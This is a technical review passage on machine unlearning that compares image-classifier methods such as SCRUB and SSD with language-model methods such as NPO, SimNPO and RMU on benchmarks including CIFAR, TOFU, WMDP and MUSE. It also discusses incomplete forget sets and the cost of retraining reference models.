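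SCRUB's zeros are also less convincing than the others. After SCRUB, the membership inference attack still classified 21% of the forgotten rocket images as training data on the ResNet18 and 30% on the ViT, compared with about 1% for the retrained networks. SCRUB took 9% as long as retraining on the ResNet18, but two thirds as long on the ViT.

Forgetting random pictures went much worse. Safa and colleagues removed between 5% and 45% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures, and a ResNet18 retrained without them always kept 99% of the original accuracy on the removed pictures. After SSD, the network's scores exactly matched the original's on every measure, whatever the size of the forget set, so SSD had almost certainly changed nothing.

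The retrained network is the standard for successful unlearning, so it cannot fail. Safa and colleagues nevertheless write that retraining and SSD both fail to unlearn random pictures on the ViT, while the incompetent teacher and relabelling succeed. With 5% of the pictures removed, the retrained ViT was as accurate on those pictures as the original. The incompetent teacher lowered accuracy on them to 80% of the original figure and on the retained pictures to 89%, which is just damage relative to retraining.

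SCRUB's result on random pictures is the strangest. With 5% of the data in the forget set, relative accuracy fell to 83% on the retained pictures and rose to 104% on the forgotten ones, the reverse of what the method is meant to do. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* also tests SCRUB on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 10% of the pictures in the forget set. There SCRUB scored 99.4% on the forgotten pictures and 94.1% on the test set, against 95.6% and 95.3% for retraining, so it hadn't forgotten much, but its accuracy hadn't collapsed either. Safa and colleagues ran SCRUB with its default settings, apart from doubling the number of epochs to four, and those settings probably explain their result. SCRUB seems fragile anyway. When the forget set grew to half of CIFAR-10, its accuracy on the forgotten pictures averaged 84.7%, with a standard deviation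 of 14 points across runs.

The same paper also tests unlearning a random tenth of Tiny ImageNet from another vision transformer, Swin-T. The retrained reference scored 85.3% on the forgotten pictures. After SalUn, SCRUB or plain fine-tuning, the network scored between 95.8% and 97.2%, so it still recognised pictures that a retrained one would have got wrong. SalUn's average gap from the reference across four measures (three accuracies and membership inference) was 7.9 points on Swin-T and 3.0 points on the ResNet-18. SCRUB's average gaps were 7.0 and 4.4 points.

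The wider gap on Swin-T may come from pre-training rather than from the transformer architecture. Swin-T started from weights pre-trained on ImageNet, while the ResNet-18 was trained from scratch. Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet at lower resolution, so even the retrained reference model had probably already been trained on larger versions of the images it was supposed to exclude. Language models are normally pre-trained on data that nobody removes. If pre-training explains the wider gap, part of the difficulty with language models already exists in vision.

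### A classifier that reads hotel reviews

For text, Safa and colleagues used MARBERT, a transformer pre-trained on 128 GB of Arabic. They fine-tuned it to classify 40,000 hotel reviews by rating, then tried to make it forget all reviews with a given rating. Because the model outputs one label per review, this is class forgetting again, with the usual classifier loss. It tests whether the methods work on text input, but not whether they work on a model that generates text.

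Each cell in the table lists relative accuracy on the forgotten rating, then on the other four ratings.

| Rating forgotten | Retrained | SSD | Incompetent teacher | UNSIR | SCRUB | Random relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 / 100 | 3 / 100 | 0 / 87 | 0 / 86 | 0 / 42 | 0 / 42 |
| 2 | 46 / 102 | 0 / 96 | 2 / 94 | 0 / 84 | 0 / 45 | 0 / 46 |
| 3 | 46 / 104 | 48 / 105 | 0 / 95 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 44 | 0 / 53 |
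| 4 | 2 / 112 | 101 / 100 | 51 / 79 | 0 / 94 | 0 / 43 | 0 / 64 |
| 5 | 35 / 104 | 39 / 101 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 95 | 0 / 44 | 0 / 48 |

SCRUB and relabelling ruined the model whichever rating they were used to remove. After relabelling, accuracy on the whole test set was 41.54% of the original whether the rating removed was 1, 2 or 3. Three different unlearning runs would be unlikely to match to two decimal places unless the network had ended up giving every review the same label.

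Safa and colleagues' conclusion that SCRUB cannot unlearn textual information is too strong, because they again ran it with default settings, which had already failed on random CIFAR-10 pictures, whereas they chose a separate SSD threshold for each rating. The incompetent teacher and UNSIR removed most of the ratings and kept between 84% and 100% of the accuracy on the rest. The exceptions were the teacher's result on rating 4 and a slightly sharper loss for rating 1 than on images. The image methods as a group evidently don't fail just because the input is text.

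SSD failed on rating 4 but came close to the retrained model on rating 5, although Safa and colleagues say it failed on both, the two largest classes. On rating 4, SSD barely changed the scores, while retraining reduced accuracy on that rating to 2%. On rating 5, SSD ended at 39% and the retrained model at 35%, one of the closest matches in the table. A large forget set limits SSD's importance ratio, which may have contributed to the failure on rating 4. This can't be the whole explanation, because SSD did change the model for rating 5, with a threshold three times as high.

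The retrained network used as the reference is a bigger problem. A network retrained without one-star reviews should score zero on them, as the networks retrained without rockets did on rockets. Yet the retrained MARBERT kept 66% of the original accuracy on one-star reviews, and between 35% and 46% on three of the other ratings. Safa and colleagues attribute the difficulty of unlearning in this experiment to unequal class sizes, but those would not teach a network a label absent from its training data. Perhaps some of the reviews stayed in the retain set, or the retraining started from a model already fine-tuned on all five ratings. Either would make the retrained network's scores useless as a standard, and then a 0% from the incompetent teacher might be closer to real retraining than SSD's 48% on rating 3.

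Star ratings also overlap with each other more than rockets overlap with other image classes. A four-star review reads much like a five-star one, so a method that removes one rating has to disturb features used to recognize the other. Forgetting one of two similar dog breeds would be a fairer image comparison.

### SCRUB and SSD on a model that writes

Li and colleagues ran both methods on Zephyr-7B, an open chat model with about seven billion weights. Their benchmark, WMDP, has 4,157 multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. They aimed to lower the biology and cybersecurity scores to that level without affecting anything else, and did not try to unlearn chemistry.

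For biology, the forget set consisted of the scientific papers from which experts had written the questions. For cybersecurity, it was passages from GitHub, and the retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. SCRUB needed little adaptation. Li and colleagues used the next-token loss on Wikitext where the image version uses labels. For SSD, they computed each parameter's importance from the next-token loss.

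"The WMDP Benchmark" compared the image-classifier methods SCRUB and SSD with LLMU, an earlier method for language models, and with RMU, the paper's own method, which disrupts the model's internal activations on hazardous text. It measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and conversational ability with MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades the model's written answers.

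| Model | Biology | Cyber | Chemistry | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| SCRUB | 43.8% | 39.3% | 40.4% | 51.2% | 1.43 |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| LLMU | 59.5% | 39.5% | 41.4% | 44.7% | 1.00 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 7.10 |

(Li and colleagues revised the paper after its first release, which had somewhat different figures and an earlier version of RMU. These are the revised ones.)

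Guessing is worth 25 points, so the percentages here cover only the part of each score above that. SSD, which is designed to pick out specialised weights, removed 35% of this part in biology, its main target. It removed more in the untargeted subjects, with losses of 53% in MMLU and 58% in chemistry.

SCRUB was more selective, removing 51% of the above-chance score in biology and 21% in MMLU. But it does not count as a partial success, because the MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.43. The model could hardly hold a conversation, though it could still do moderately well on an exam.

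The way Li and colleagues score multiple-choice questions helps explain how both can be true. They give the model the question and its four options and check which of the letters A, B, C and D gets the highest score as the next token. This is a single choice among four labels, much like a classifier's, whereas MT-Bench requires hundreds of consecutive choices from the full vocabulary. SCRUB had moderate losses on the multiple-choice questions but failed MT-Bench, as one would expect if generation is a large part of the problem. SSD showed the opposite pattern, scoring 5.48 on MT-Bench but the lowest of all on MMLU, so it must have done a different kind of harm.

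LLMU, which was built for language models, did worse than SCRUB on biology, MMLU and MT-Bench. A cautious conclusion is that most methods available in early 2024 failed at this task, wherever they came from. The experiment doesn't show that the failure is specific to methods from image classification.

RMU wasn't precise either. It cut accuracy on MMLU's virology questions, which test ordinary rather than hazardous knowledge, from 52.4% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Accuracy on the computer security questions fell from 65% to 45%. SCRUB lowered accuracy less in both subjects, but it had also removed less of the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

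### Gradient ascent and SFR-on on invented authors

The most favourable evidence for transfer comes from *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement*, whose method is called SFR-on. Each cycle of the method starts with one step of gradient ascent on the forget set, which changes only the weights with a high ratio of Fisher importances, much as in SSD. Examples that the model already gets badly wrong count for less in this step, which keeps the loss from growing uncontrollably. A few steps of ordinary training on the retain set then repair the damage, and the model moves towards the repaired weights. The repair replaces the second derivatives in the paper's theoretical update rule and takes less computation.

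The language test used Phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on TOFU's invented authors. The paper also tests two simpler methods on both images and text. One is gradient ascent alone, and the other adds the retain set, which is the idea behind NegGrad+ and is called gradient difference in the language literature. The table shows the loss of general performance relative to the retrained reference. General performance is measured by test accuracy for images and, for TOFU, by "model utility", a combined score for what the model should still know.

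| Method | CIFAR-10, 10% of pictures forgotten | CIFAR-100, 10% of pictures forgotten | TOFU, 5% of authors forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 8.7% | 33.3% | 40.9% |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 3.5% | not tested | 23.0% |
| SFR-on | 1.2% | 3.2% | 13.5% |

The methods rank in the same order on text as on images, which is some support for the claim that the analysis carries over. All of them do more damage on text. But gradient ascent lost 9% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100, with the same network and the same share of images removed, and this increase was larger than the one from CIFAR-100 to a language model. Comparing TOFU only with CIFAR-10 would therefore attribute to text a difference that mostly appears between the two image datasets. For SFR-on, the larger increase comes with the move to text. The percentages are only a rough guide, because test accuracy and model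 utility are quite different measures.

TOFU also measures how well the model has forgotten. It compares the probabilities that the unlearned and retrained models each assign to wrong answers relative to the right one, and tests statistically whether the two sets of results could have come from the same distribution. A low p-value means the test detects a difference between the models. SFR-on scored 0.63 and gradient ascent 0.03. The best method designed for language models, which combines gradient difference with negative preference optimisation (a less aggressive method related to gradient ascent), scored 0.55 and kept slightly less utility than SFR-on.

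A high p-value is weak evidence of equality, because too little data can also produce one. TOFU has only 20 questions for each author, according to *DualOptim+* (2026). When the request was to forget a single author, every method scored at least 0.95, including gradient ascent. Requests this small can't be used to tell good methods from bad ones, and the same is true for images. When the forget set was one CIFAR-10 picture, every method came within 0.06 points of the reference on average, and the network still classified the picture correctly, as the retrained network did.

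SFR-on did well on both images and a language model when compared with proper references. However, the language-model result comes from one small model and one benchmark, TOFU, whose invented facts the model had only just learned. The paper's TOFU table omits SCRUB, SalUn, relabelling and the incompetent teacher, which all appear in its image tables. Its limitations paragraph describes language models as untested, although the appendix reports results on one.

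### Why the scores are hard to compare

Tuning doesn't explain all the poor results, although the two SCRUB results on CIFAR-10 make it an obvious explanation to consider. Li and colleagues tried six values of one SCRUB constant and three learning rates, and for SSD they tried 36 combinations of threshold and dampening constant. They put far more effort into tuning than Safa and colleagues put into SCRUB, and still got poor results.

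For SSD, Li and colleagues settled on searching thresholds from 0.1 to 5 after some manual exploration, whereas Safa and colleagues never went below 2 on any network. A threshold below 1 lets SSD shrink weights that matter less for the forget set than for the retain set, and there would be little reason to try that if higher values had worked. This suggests that the strongly specialised weights SSD relies on are scarcer in a language model, or at least that the contrast between biology papers and Wikipedia doesn't reveal them. The comparison is loose, since the ratio of a weight's importance for the two sets also depends on which data the experimenter chooses for each.

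Choosing when to stop training is also a form of tuning. According to *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026), language-model methods usually train for a fixed number of steps and save several intermediate versions of the model, from which the experimenter later picks one using validation data. Methods like gradient ascent do more damage the longer they run, so this choice can determine whether the result looks like a compromise or a ruined model. Results reported for "gradient ascent" in two papers may come from runs stopped at very different points.

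The language model Phi-1.5 has over a hundred times as many weights as the image classifier ResNet18, and Zephyr-7B has over six hundred times as many. Researchers often choose small language models for practical reasons. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) gives the need for repeated fine-tuning and evaluation as a reason for using Phi-1.5. The available evidence suggests that unlearning is no harder in larger language models. Di Gennaro and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes and then applied two unlearning methods. Larger models memorised more during fine-tuning, especially word for word. After unlearning, though, the remaining traces of the forgotten text were about equal across sizes, and the larger models kept more of their general ability.

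Their two methods were designed for language models, so this may not hold for SCRUB or SSD. Li and colleagues could have checked on Yi-34B and the still larger Mixtral-8x7B, but they tested only RMU on those models because the other methods had done so badly on Zephyr.

The image classifiers have the advantage of complete forget sets. So does TOFU, which *DualOptim+* describes as "an ideal scenario with full data access". In the WMDP experiment, nobody knew which pre-training texts Zephyr had learned its biology from, so the scientific papers served as the forget set instead. Li and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason SCRUB did poorly, citing an earlier finding by Goel and colleagues that SCRUB did badly when the forget set lacked most of the relevant examples. If they are right, SCRUB's result on Zephyr has less to do with text than with the incomplete forget set, which would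 be a problem for any model.

Finally, the experiments have different goals. WMDP measures a capability, so its target is 25%. Retraining Zephyr without those particular papers might not bring its score near that, because textbooks and other articles cover much of the same biology. If the retrained model scored 45%, SCRUB's 43.8% in biology would be almost exactly right for data removal, and RMU's 31.2% would be too low. We can't tell without the retrained model. The collapse in conversation would be a failure under either goal.

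## Why the forgetting loss behaves differently when the output is text

SCRUB left Zephyr-7B able to answer four-option multiple-choice questions but hardly able to hold a conversation. The loss that forgetting methods try to raise may be part of the reason. This loss has no upper limit for images or text, so gradient ascent has no natural stopping point for either. But a classifier's loss has one term for each image, while the loss for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens is a sum of $T$ terms. Training computes each term given the correct earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones.

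### Twelve words, three of them facts

One of TOFU's invented authors is called Hsiao Yun-Hwa. Suppose a model has to forget this sentence about her parents, in which bold type marks the facts:

> Her father worked as a **civil engineer** and her mother was **unemployed**.

Only three of the twelve words carry information about the family, and "engineer" adds little after "civil". The model needs the other nine for every other biography, but the loss weights all twelve equally. If each word is one token, gradient ascent can make the sentence $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times less likely by dividing the probability of "civil" by that number and leaving the rest unchanged. It can also do so by cutting the probability of every word, including "as" and "a", to 43% of what it was. Both changes raise the loss by 10, but the second damages the model's English.

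The forgetting loss does less unintended damage to a classifier. A classifier's last layer has separate weights for each label, so the weights that compute the final score for "rocket" are used only for that label, although all the classes share the layers below. In a language model, the weights that compute the score for "a" are used in every sentence where "a" might come next.

The forgetting loss also pushes on each token's score at full strength once the model has stopped predicting that token, and continues until someone ends the training run. The same happens with an image classifier's label.

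Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) ran gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat after fine-tuning it on TOFU, and in *Negative Preference Optimization* they call the result catastrophic collapse. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors in TOFU, its resemblance to the retrained reference peaked at the sixth update and then fell sharply. With 5% or 10% of the authors, the p-value that measures this resemblance never reached 0.05, their minimum for meaningful forgetting. General performance soon dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. Stopping early helps, but the right moment varied from case to case and they found no pattern.

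If shared wording causes the damage, ascent should do less harm when the text to be forgotten has little in common with the rest of the training data. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, compared forgetting unusual and ordinary text in a translation model with 220 million weights. The model could forget unusual text with almost no harm to its translations, although this took more steps. When it had to forget ordinary sentence pairs, its translations quickly got worse, which would not have happened with retraining. It also forgot similar sentences elsewhere in the training data. Similar sentences from outside the training data were almost unaffected. This fits the shared-wording explanation less well, because damage to ordinary wording should also affect new sentences.

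### What to teach instead of the old answer

Random relabelling may teach an image classifier to call a rocket a tulip, which is wrong but still a well-formed answer. A language model trained on random tokens learns to write noise, because twelve tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 32,000 almost never form a sentence. Researchers have tried several substitutes for random tokens.

The simplest is a refusal. In *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested training on the questions to be forgotten, paired with 100 variants of "I don't know". The model also learned to refuse similar questions about authors it should remember. Adding the usual retain loss, which keeps the correct answers probable, did not prevent this. A likely reason is that a refusal only has to be more probable than the true answer at the first token. Once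 the model has written "I", it continues with the refusal, even if it would still give the later words of the true answer a high probability. Yuan and colleagues' remedy, answer preservation, compares the probabilities of a refusal and the true answer on retained questions, and corrects the model more strongly as the refusal's probability approaches the true answer's.

Another substitute is a plausible false answer, such as a different occupation for the father. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, list several methods that use a second language model to write such answers. Training on them keeps the form of the sentence but teaches the model a falsehood. Retraining has roughly the same effect. A Llama 2 model fine-tuned without a tenth of the authors, including Hsiao Yun-Hwa, gave her father's occupation as makeup artist and her mother's as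 research scientist. GPT-4o classified 74% of that model's answers about the missing authors as hallucinations. Yuan and colleagues reject the retrained model as a goal because people may believe the false answers, and the person concerned may have to reveal the truth to correct them. If the aim is data removal, though, such false answers are acceptable.

Yuan and colleagues prefer maximum entropy, which trains the model to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. At each position of the question and the answer, they minimise the KL divergence between the model's prediction $P_t$ and the uniform distribution over the $K$ tokens of the vocabulary:

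$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_t \,\|\, \mathcal{U}_K\big),$$

where $T$ now counts the tokens of both. This is the nearest thing to relabelling in a classifier, which also ends with the probability spread over the wrong answers. With 32,000 tokens, the ordinary loss settles at $\log 32{,}000 \approx 10.4$ per token, and going further brings no gain. It teaches the model to guess at random, as an untrained network would. A model retrained without the data would still write fluent sentences.

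### Negative preference optimisation

Zhang and colleagues kept gradient ascent but made it weaken as it succeeds. Their starting point was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains chat models on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer $y_w$ relative to the rejected answer $y_l$, with both measured against the original model:

$$-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\theta_o}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\theta_o}(y_l\mid x)}\right), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

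A forget set contains only answers to reject, so they dropped the term with $y_w$. Write $r = p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\theta_o}(y\mid x)$ for the probability of the forgotten answer as a fraction of what it was before unlearning. With a factor of 2 for convenience, the loss for one example becomes

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\big(1+r^\beta\big).$$

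This negative preference optimisation (NPO) loss falls as the answer becomes less likely, but it cannot fall below zero. Its gradient is

$$\nabla\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2r^\beta}{1+r^\beta}\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The last factor is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so NPO is gradient ascent with a varying weight. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight starts at 1 and falls to about 0.54 when the answer is $e^{10}$ times less likely than under the original model, and to about 0.013 when it is $e^{50}$ times less likely. In a 20-token answer, the average token then keeps 61% and 8% of its original probability, respectively. The weight in gradient ascent is always 1, and NPO becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

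The weight NPO puts on the gradient never reaches zero, so NPO slows the drift without stopping it. For logistic regression, Zhang and colleagues prove that the distance from the original parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO, assuming that the forgotten inputs have little in common. Going from 100 steps to 10,000 multiplies the first distance by 100 and roughly doubles the second. Logistic regression is a classifier, so the runaway loss isn't limited to text models.

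On TOFU, only the NPO variants passed the 0.05 threshold when the model had to forget 5% of the authors. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss passed it while keeping most of the model's general performance. This combination also worked for 50% and even 90% of the authors when the retain loss was weighted more heavily.

Up to a point, more weight on the retain loss also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the particular fact, leaving a fluent sentence with the wrong name, much like the retrained model's answer. They also found that the forgetting model's distance from the original on the forget set exploded under gradient ascent but levelled off under NPO, and concluded that maximising this distance is a poor objective. SCRUB's forgetting term maximises a closely related distance, which may help explain what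 happened to Zephyr.

### The weight at the start

Unlearning begins with a copy of the original model, so $r$ is 1 for every example and NPO starts out as plain gradient ascent. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, found that most weights stayed near 1 during the first epoch, when general performance dropped further than under their own variant. They also found that NPO came closer to the retrained model on the longer half of TOFU's answers (0.81) than on the shorter half (0.58). Their variant, SimNPO, removes the original model from the formula and uses the average log-probability per token:

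$$\ell_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right),$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer. The weight on each example is now always below $2/|y|$, so long answers no longer dominate the early updates.

The dependence on a starting model also causes problems when deletion requests arrive one after another. Yuan and colleagues had a model forget 1% of TOFU at a time, and the model's general performance under NPO fell to almost nothing within a few requests, although a single request for 5% or 10% had been tolerable. Each request used the latest model as its reference, which reset the weight to 1. Keeping the first model as the reference stabilised the results, but the operator then has to store a model that still contains everything people asked to delete.

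Fan and colleagues compared the methods on TOFU with 5% of the authors in the forget set. They describe every method except gradient ascent alone and the "I don't know" training as combining a forgetting loss with an explicit retain loss. The last column shows how much the model's answers overlap with the true ones for invented authors it should remember.

| Method | Match with retrained model (p-value) | Model utility | Overlap, retained authors |
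|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained reference | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | below 0.001 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| "I don't know" | below 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

The retain set improved model utility more than NPO did. Adding it to gradient ascent raised utility from 0 to 0.56, and replacing ascent with NPO added another 0.01. NPO instead improved the match with the retrained model on the forgotten authors. Overlap on the retained authors fell by about half, but the utility score understates this loss because it also averages over real authors and general facts, which NPO hardly affected.

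### Aiming at fewer words

One fix is to apply the forgetting loss only to words like "civil" and "unemployed". Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*. They used ChatGPT to separate unwanted words from general ones in TOFU's answers. For longer texts, they hid one word at a time and counted it as general if DistilBERT, a small language model, predicted it correctly. "Engineer" after "civil" would probably count as general.

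In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, NPO without a retain loss cut utility from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words in the forget set helped, but utility still fell by 74%, so applying NPO to the general words caused only part of the damage. The loss on the general words rose even when NPO was not applied to them, because the model uses the same weights to predict both kinds of words.

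They also kept training the model on the general words within the forgotten answers, and made the loss act directly on the raw score of the unwanted word. A model can make "civil" less likely by lowering that word's raw score or by raising the scores of thousands of other tokens, and NPO doesn't distinguish between the two. The full method kept over 85% utility when up to 5% of the authors were forgotten, and 70% when 10% were.

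NPO's failure here is puzzling given how small its weight becomes. The optimiser may partly explain it. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each update so that the overall size of the gradient matters little. Without a retain loss, a weight that shrinks on every example at once might therefore slow training much less than the formula suggests. When a retain loss is included, the retained data determines more of the update as the weight shrinks.

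Di Gennaro and colleagues set a separate stopping point for each token. A loss over a whole sequence makes the original text less likely but doesn't specify what the model should predict instead. Their method, MASC, compares the score of the original token at each position with the scores of the $k$ highest-scoring alternatives, and applies the loss only where the original token still dominates. Training stops once few enough such positions remain. If the original token's probability relative to these alternatives is at most $\rho$ at a share $1-\alpha$ of the answer's $T$ positions, the chance of reproducing the whole answer is at most $\rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}$. For 20 tokens with $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, that is $0.5^{16}$, or about 1 in 65,000. The bound covers only word-for-word reproduction, and the method doesn't identify which words carry the fact, so a sentence could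 meet the condition by becoming ungrammatical while still containing "civil".

### Damage next door

The model learned about the fictional writers in TOFU through a short round of fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people it knew from pretraining. They used another 20 people for the retain loss and a third group of 20 to measure the damage. TriviaQA tests general knowledge with short questions, and GSM8K tests arithmetic.

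| Method | Utility on other people | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 51.1% | 75.5% |
| Gradient ascent with retain set | 0.24 | 7.4% | 27.1% |
| NPO with retain set | 0.21 | 0.0% | 69.3% |
| Maximum entropy with retain set | 0.49 | 48.5% | 69.5% |
| "I don't know" with retain set | 0.00 | 24.8% | 74.5% |
| "I don't know" with answer preservation | 0.53 | 33.6% | 73.2% |

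The arithmetic scores show that NPO prevented the general breakdown, but it did no better than gradient ascent on the other people and worse on trivia. Yuan and colleagues suspect that TriviaQA scores fall because its short questions and answers resemble the forget set. Shared words alone can't easily explain why maximum entropy succeeded, since it applies its loss to every word of the forgotten text, including the questions. Having a fixed target seems to matter at least as much as choosing the right tokens.

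After unlearning, a language model can also answer a harmless question correctly when it appears alone but fail when the same prompt mentions a forgotten subject. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) put a question about hazardous biology or another WMDP subject before an ordinary exam question and scored only the answer to the second. After RMU, the method that disrupts internal activations on hazardous text, the model scored 56.4% on the ordinary questions alone and 29.4% with the prefix, not far above guessing. In one example, the model correctly answered that chlorophyll makes plants green, but it produced a string of repeated letters when a preface mentioned biosecurity. Prompts often mix subjects, but a CIFAR classifier never faces this situation because each picture shows one object and gets one label.

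Ling and colleagues argue that RMU pushes the internal states for forgotten text into regions that the later layers cannot interpret. Their own method, RA², moves those states towards nearby states from retained text. Its score fell from 56.6% without the prefix to 43.0% with it, a large loss of 13.6 points. RMU fell to 29.4% with the same prefix, so the prefix alone can't explain RMU's fall.

### How far a better loss closes the gap

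The newer losses do much less well on ordinary prose than on TOFU's questions and answers. MUSE, a benchmark built from BBC news and the Harry Potter books, measures how much information from the forgotten and retained texts remains in a model. In Fan and colleagues' results on news, NPO with a retain loss lowered the score on forgotten articles from 62.9 to 56.9, while the retrained model scored 33.3. The score on retained articles fell from 54.3 to 37.6, so the model lost more of what it was supposed to keep than of what it was supposed to forget. SimNPO scored 44.8 on forgotten articles and 39.7 on retained ones.

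Results also depend heavily on settings. MUSE includes a membership inference score on which zero is ideal, positive values mean too much forgetting, and negative values mean too little. For SimNPO with a retain loss on the news articles, both using Llama-2-7B, Fan and colleagues report 73 and Zhou and colleagues report −97, close to the −100 of a model that has forgotten nothing.

A better loss combined with a retain set can therefore stop a language model from collapsing and bring it close to the retrained reference on a small set of invented facts. But it hasn't made forgetting selective for real people or news. Some of the remaining difficulty may have little to do with the loss. Xu and colleagues, who reviewed research up to August 2026, found that reported outcomes also depend on how researchers construct the target and which data they retain.

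## What must be forgotten, and what the result is compared with

Experiments on image classifiers start with a complete forget set and a reference model retrained without it, but developers of language models rarely have either. Filtering CIFAR-100 by label finds every image of a rocket, whereas even a thorough search of a pretraining corpus can miss documents relevant to the fact being removed.

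Some documents reveal a fact without stating it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, added chat logs to the pretraining data of a language model with eight billion weights. Each log had a random username and reflected an invented persona. Given a persona and ten usernames, the model picked the right username up to 34% of the time, against 10% for guessing. The leak was weak, since the 34% result took 64 copies of each log and the model did hardly better than chance at going from username to persona. Still, a developer who searched the corpus for statements about these people could easily have missed the logs.

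### When part of the forget set is missing

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, studied incomplete forget sets on images. A developer finds out after training that somebody tampered with the data, but can identify only some of the bad examples. If $S_m$ is the set of all manipulated examples and $S_f$ the part the developer has found, the fraction found is

$$\alpha = \frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}.$$

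The aim is to make the network right again on every input the tampering affects, for as small an $\alpha$ as possible.

The experiments used two kinds of tampering with the training data. The poisoning attack turned 0.3% of the pixels white in the corner of some pictures (about three pixels in a CIFAR image) and relabelled those pictures as class zero. The network then gives that label to anything with the white mark. The systematic mislabelling swapped the labels on half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and on half the maples and half the oaks in CIFAR-100.

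With 500 poisoned pictures, 1% of the data, retraining without the identified ones brought no improvement while $\alpha$ was below 80%. The poisoned pictures left in the retain set were enough for the network to relearn the trick. SCRUB and plain fine-tuning did poorly for the same reason, since they also train on the retain set. With swapped labels, retraining worked steadily better as the developer found more of them.

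The retrained network meets the requirement for data removal because it was not trained on the identified pictures, but it is the wrong standard for judging whether the behaviour has been removed. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point about retraining when some of the bad data has not been identified.

SSD, which shrinks specialised weights, removed the poison when only 10% of the poisoned pictures had been identified, but it lowered accuracy by about 9 points on other CIFAR-10 pictures and 3 points on CIFAR-100. It had no effect on the swapped labels. Goel and colleagues found that the importance ratios SSD uses to select weights included a few extreme values for the poison, up to about 800, but none above 200 for the swapped labels. Apparently a few weights connect a white mark to a label, whereas many weights each contribute a little to the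 confusion between cats and dogs.

SCRUB did well in one setting, a medical dataset with only two labels (tumour tissue present or absent), where pushing the network away from a wrong label leaves only the right one. This success is unlikely to carry over to language models, because a model pushed away from a wrong word could still produce any of tens of thousands of others.

Li and colleagues suggest that SCRUB did poorly on WMDP because the forget set lacked many of Zephyr's sources. This is plausible, but the analogy with the poisoned pictures is loose. In the image experiment, the examples the developer had missed were in the retain set, so SCRUB kept training on them. Zephyr's retain set was Wikitext, which would contain some biology but few of the missing sources. SSD's result doesn't fit well either. SSD coped best when poisoned pictures were missing from the forget set, yet it removed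 less biology than SCRUB did. Perhaps knowledge of biology is more like the confusion between cats and dogs than like a white mark.

So the problem isn't specific to language, but experimenters had to create it deliberately for images, whereas it is normal for facts in a pretraining corpus. A developer could try to use the known examples to find the rest, but Goel and colleagues warn that this may be impossible when the known set is small and the tampering is hard to detect. In their poisoning experiment, the developer has at most 500 examples, each a picture made up of 3,072 numbers.

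### The price of a reference

Fan and colleagues retrained their ResNet-18 in 43 minutes. For GPT-4, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) cite an estimated training cost of over $100 million in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*. A strict test also needs many reference models, because it compares distributions of models. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) point out in *TOFU* that the evaluation proposed for a 2023 unlearning competition involved more than 500 copies of the model. Retraining 500 ResNet-18s would take about 15 days on one machine, while training 500 models at $100 million each would cost $50 billion.

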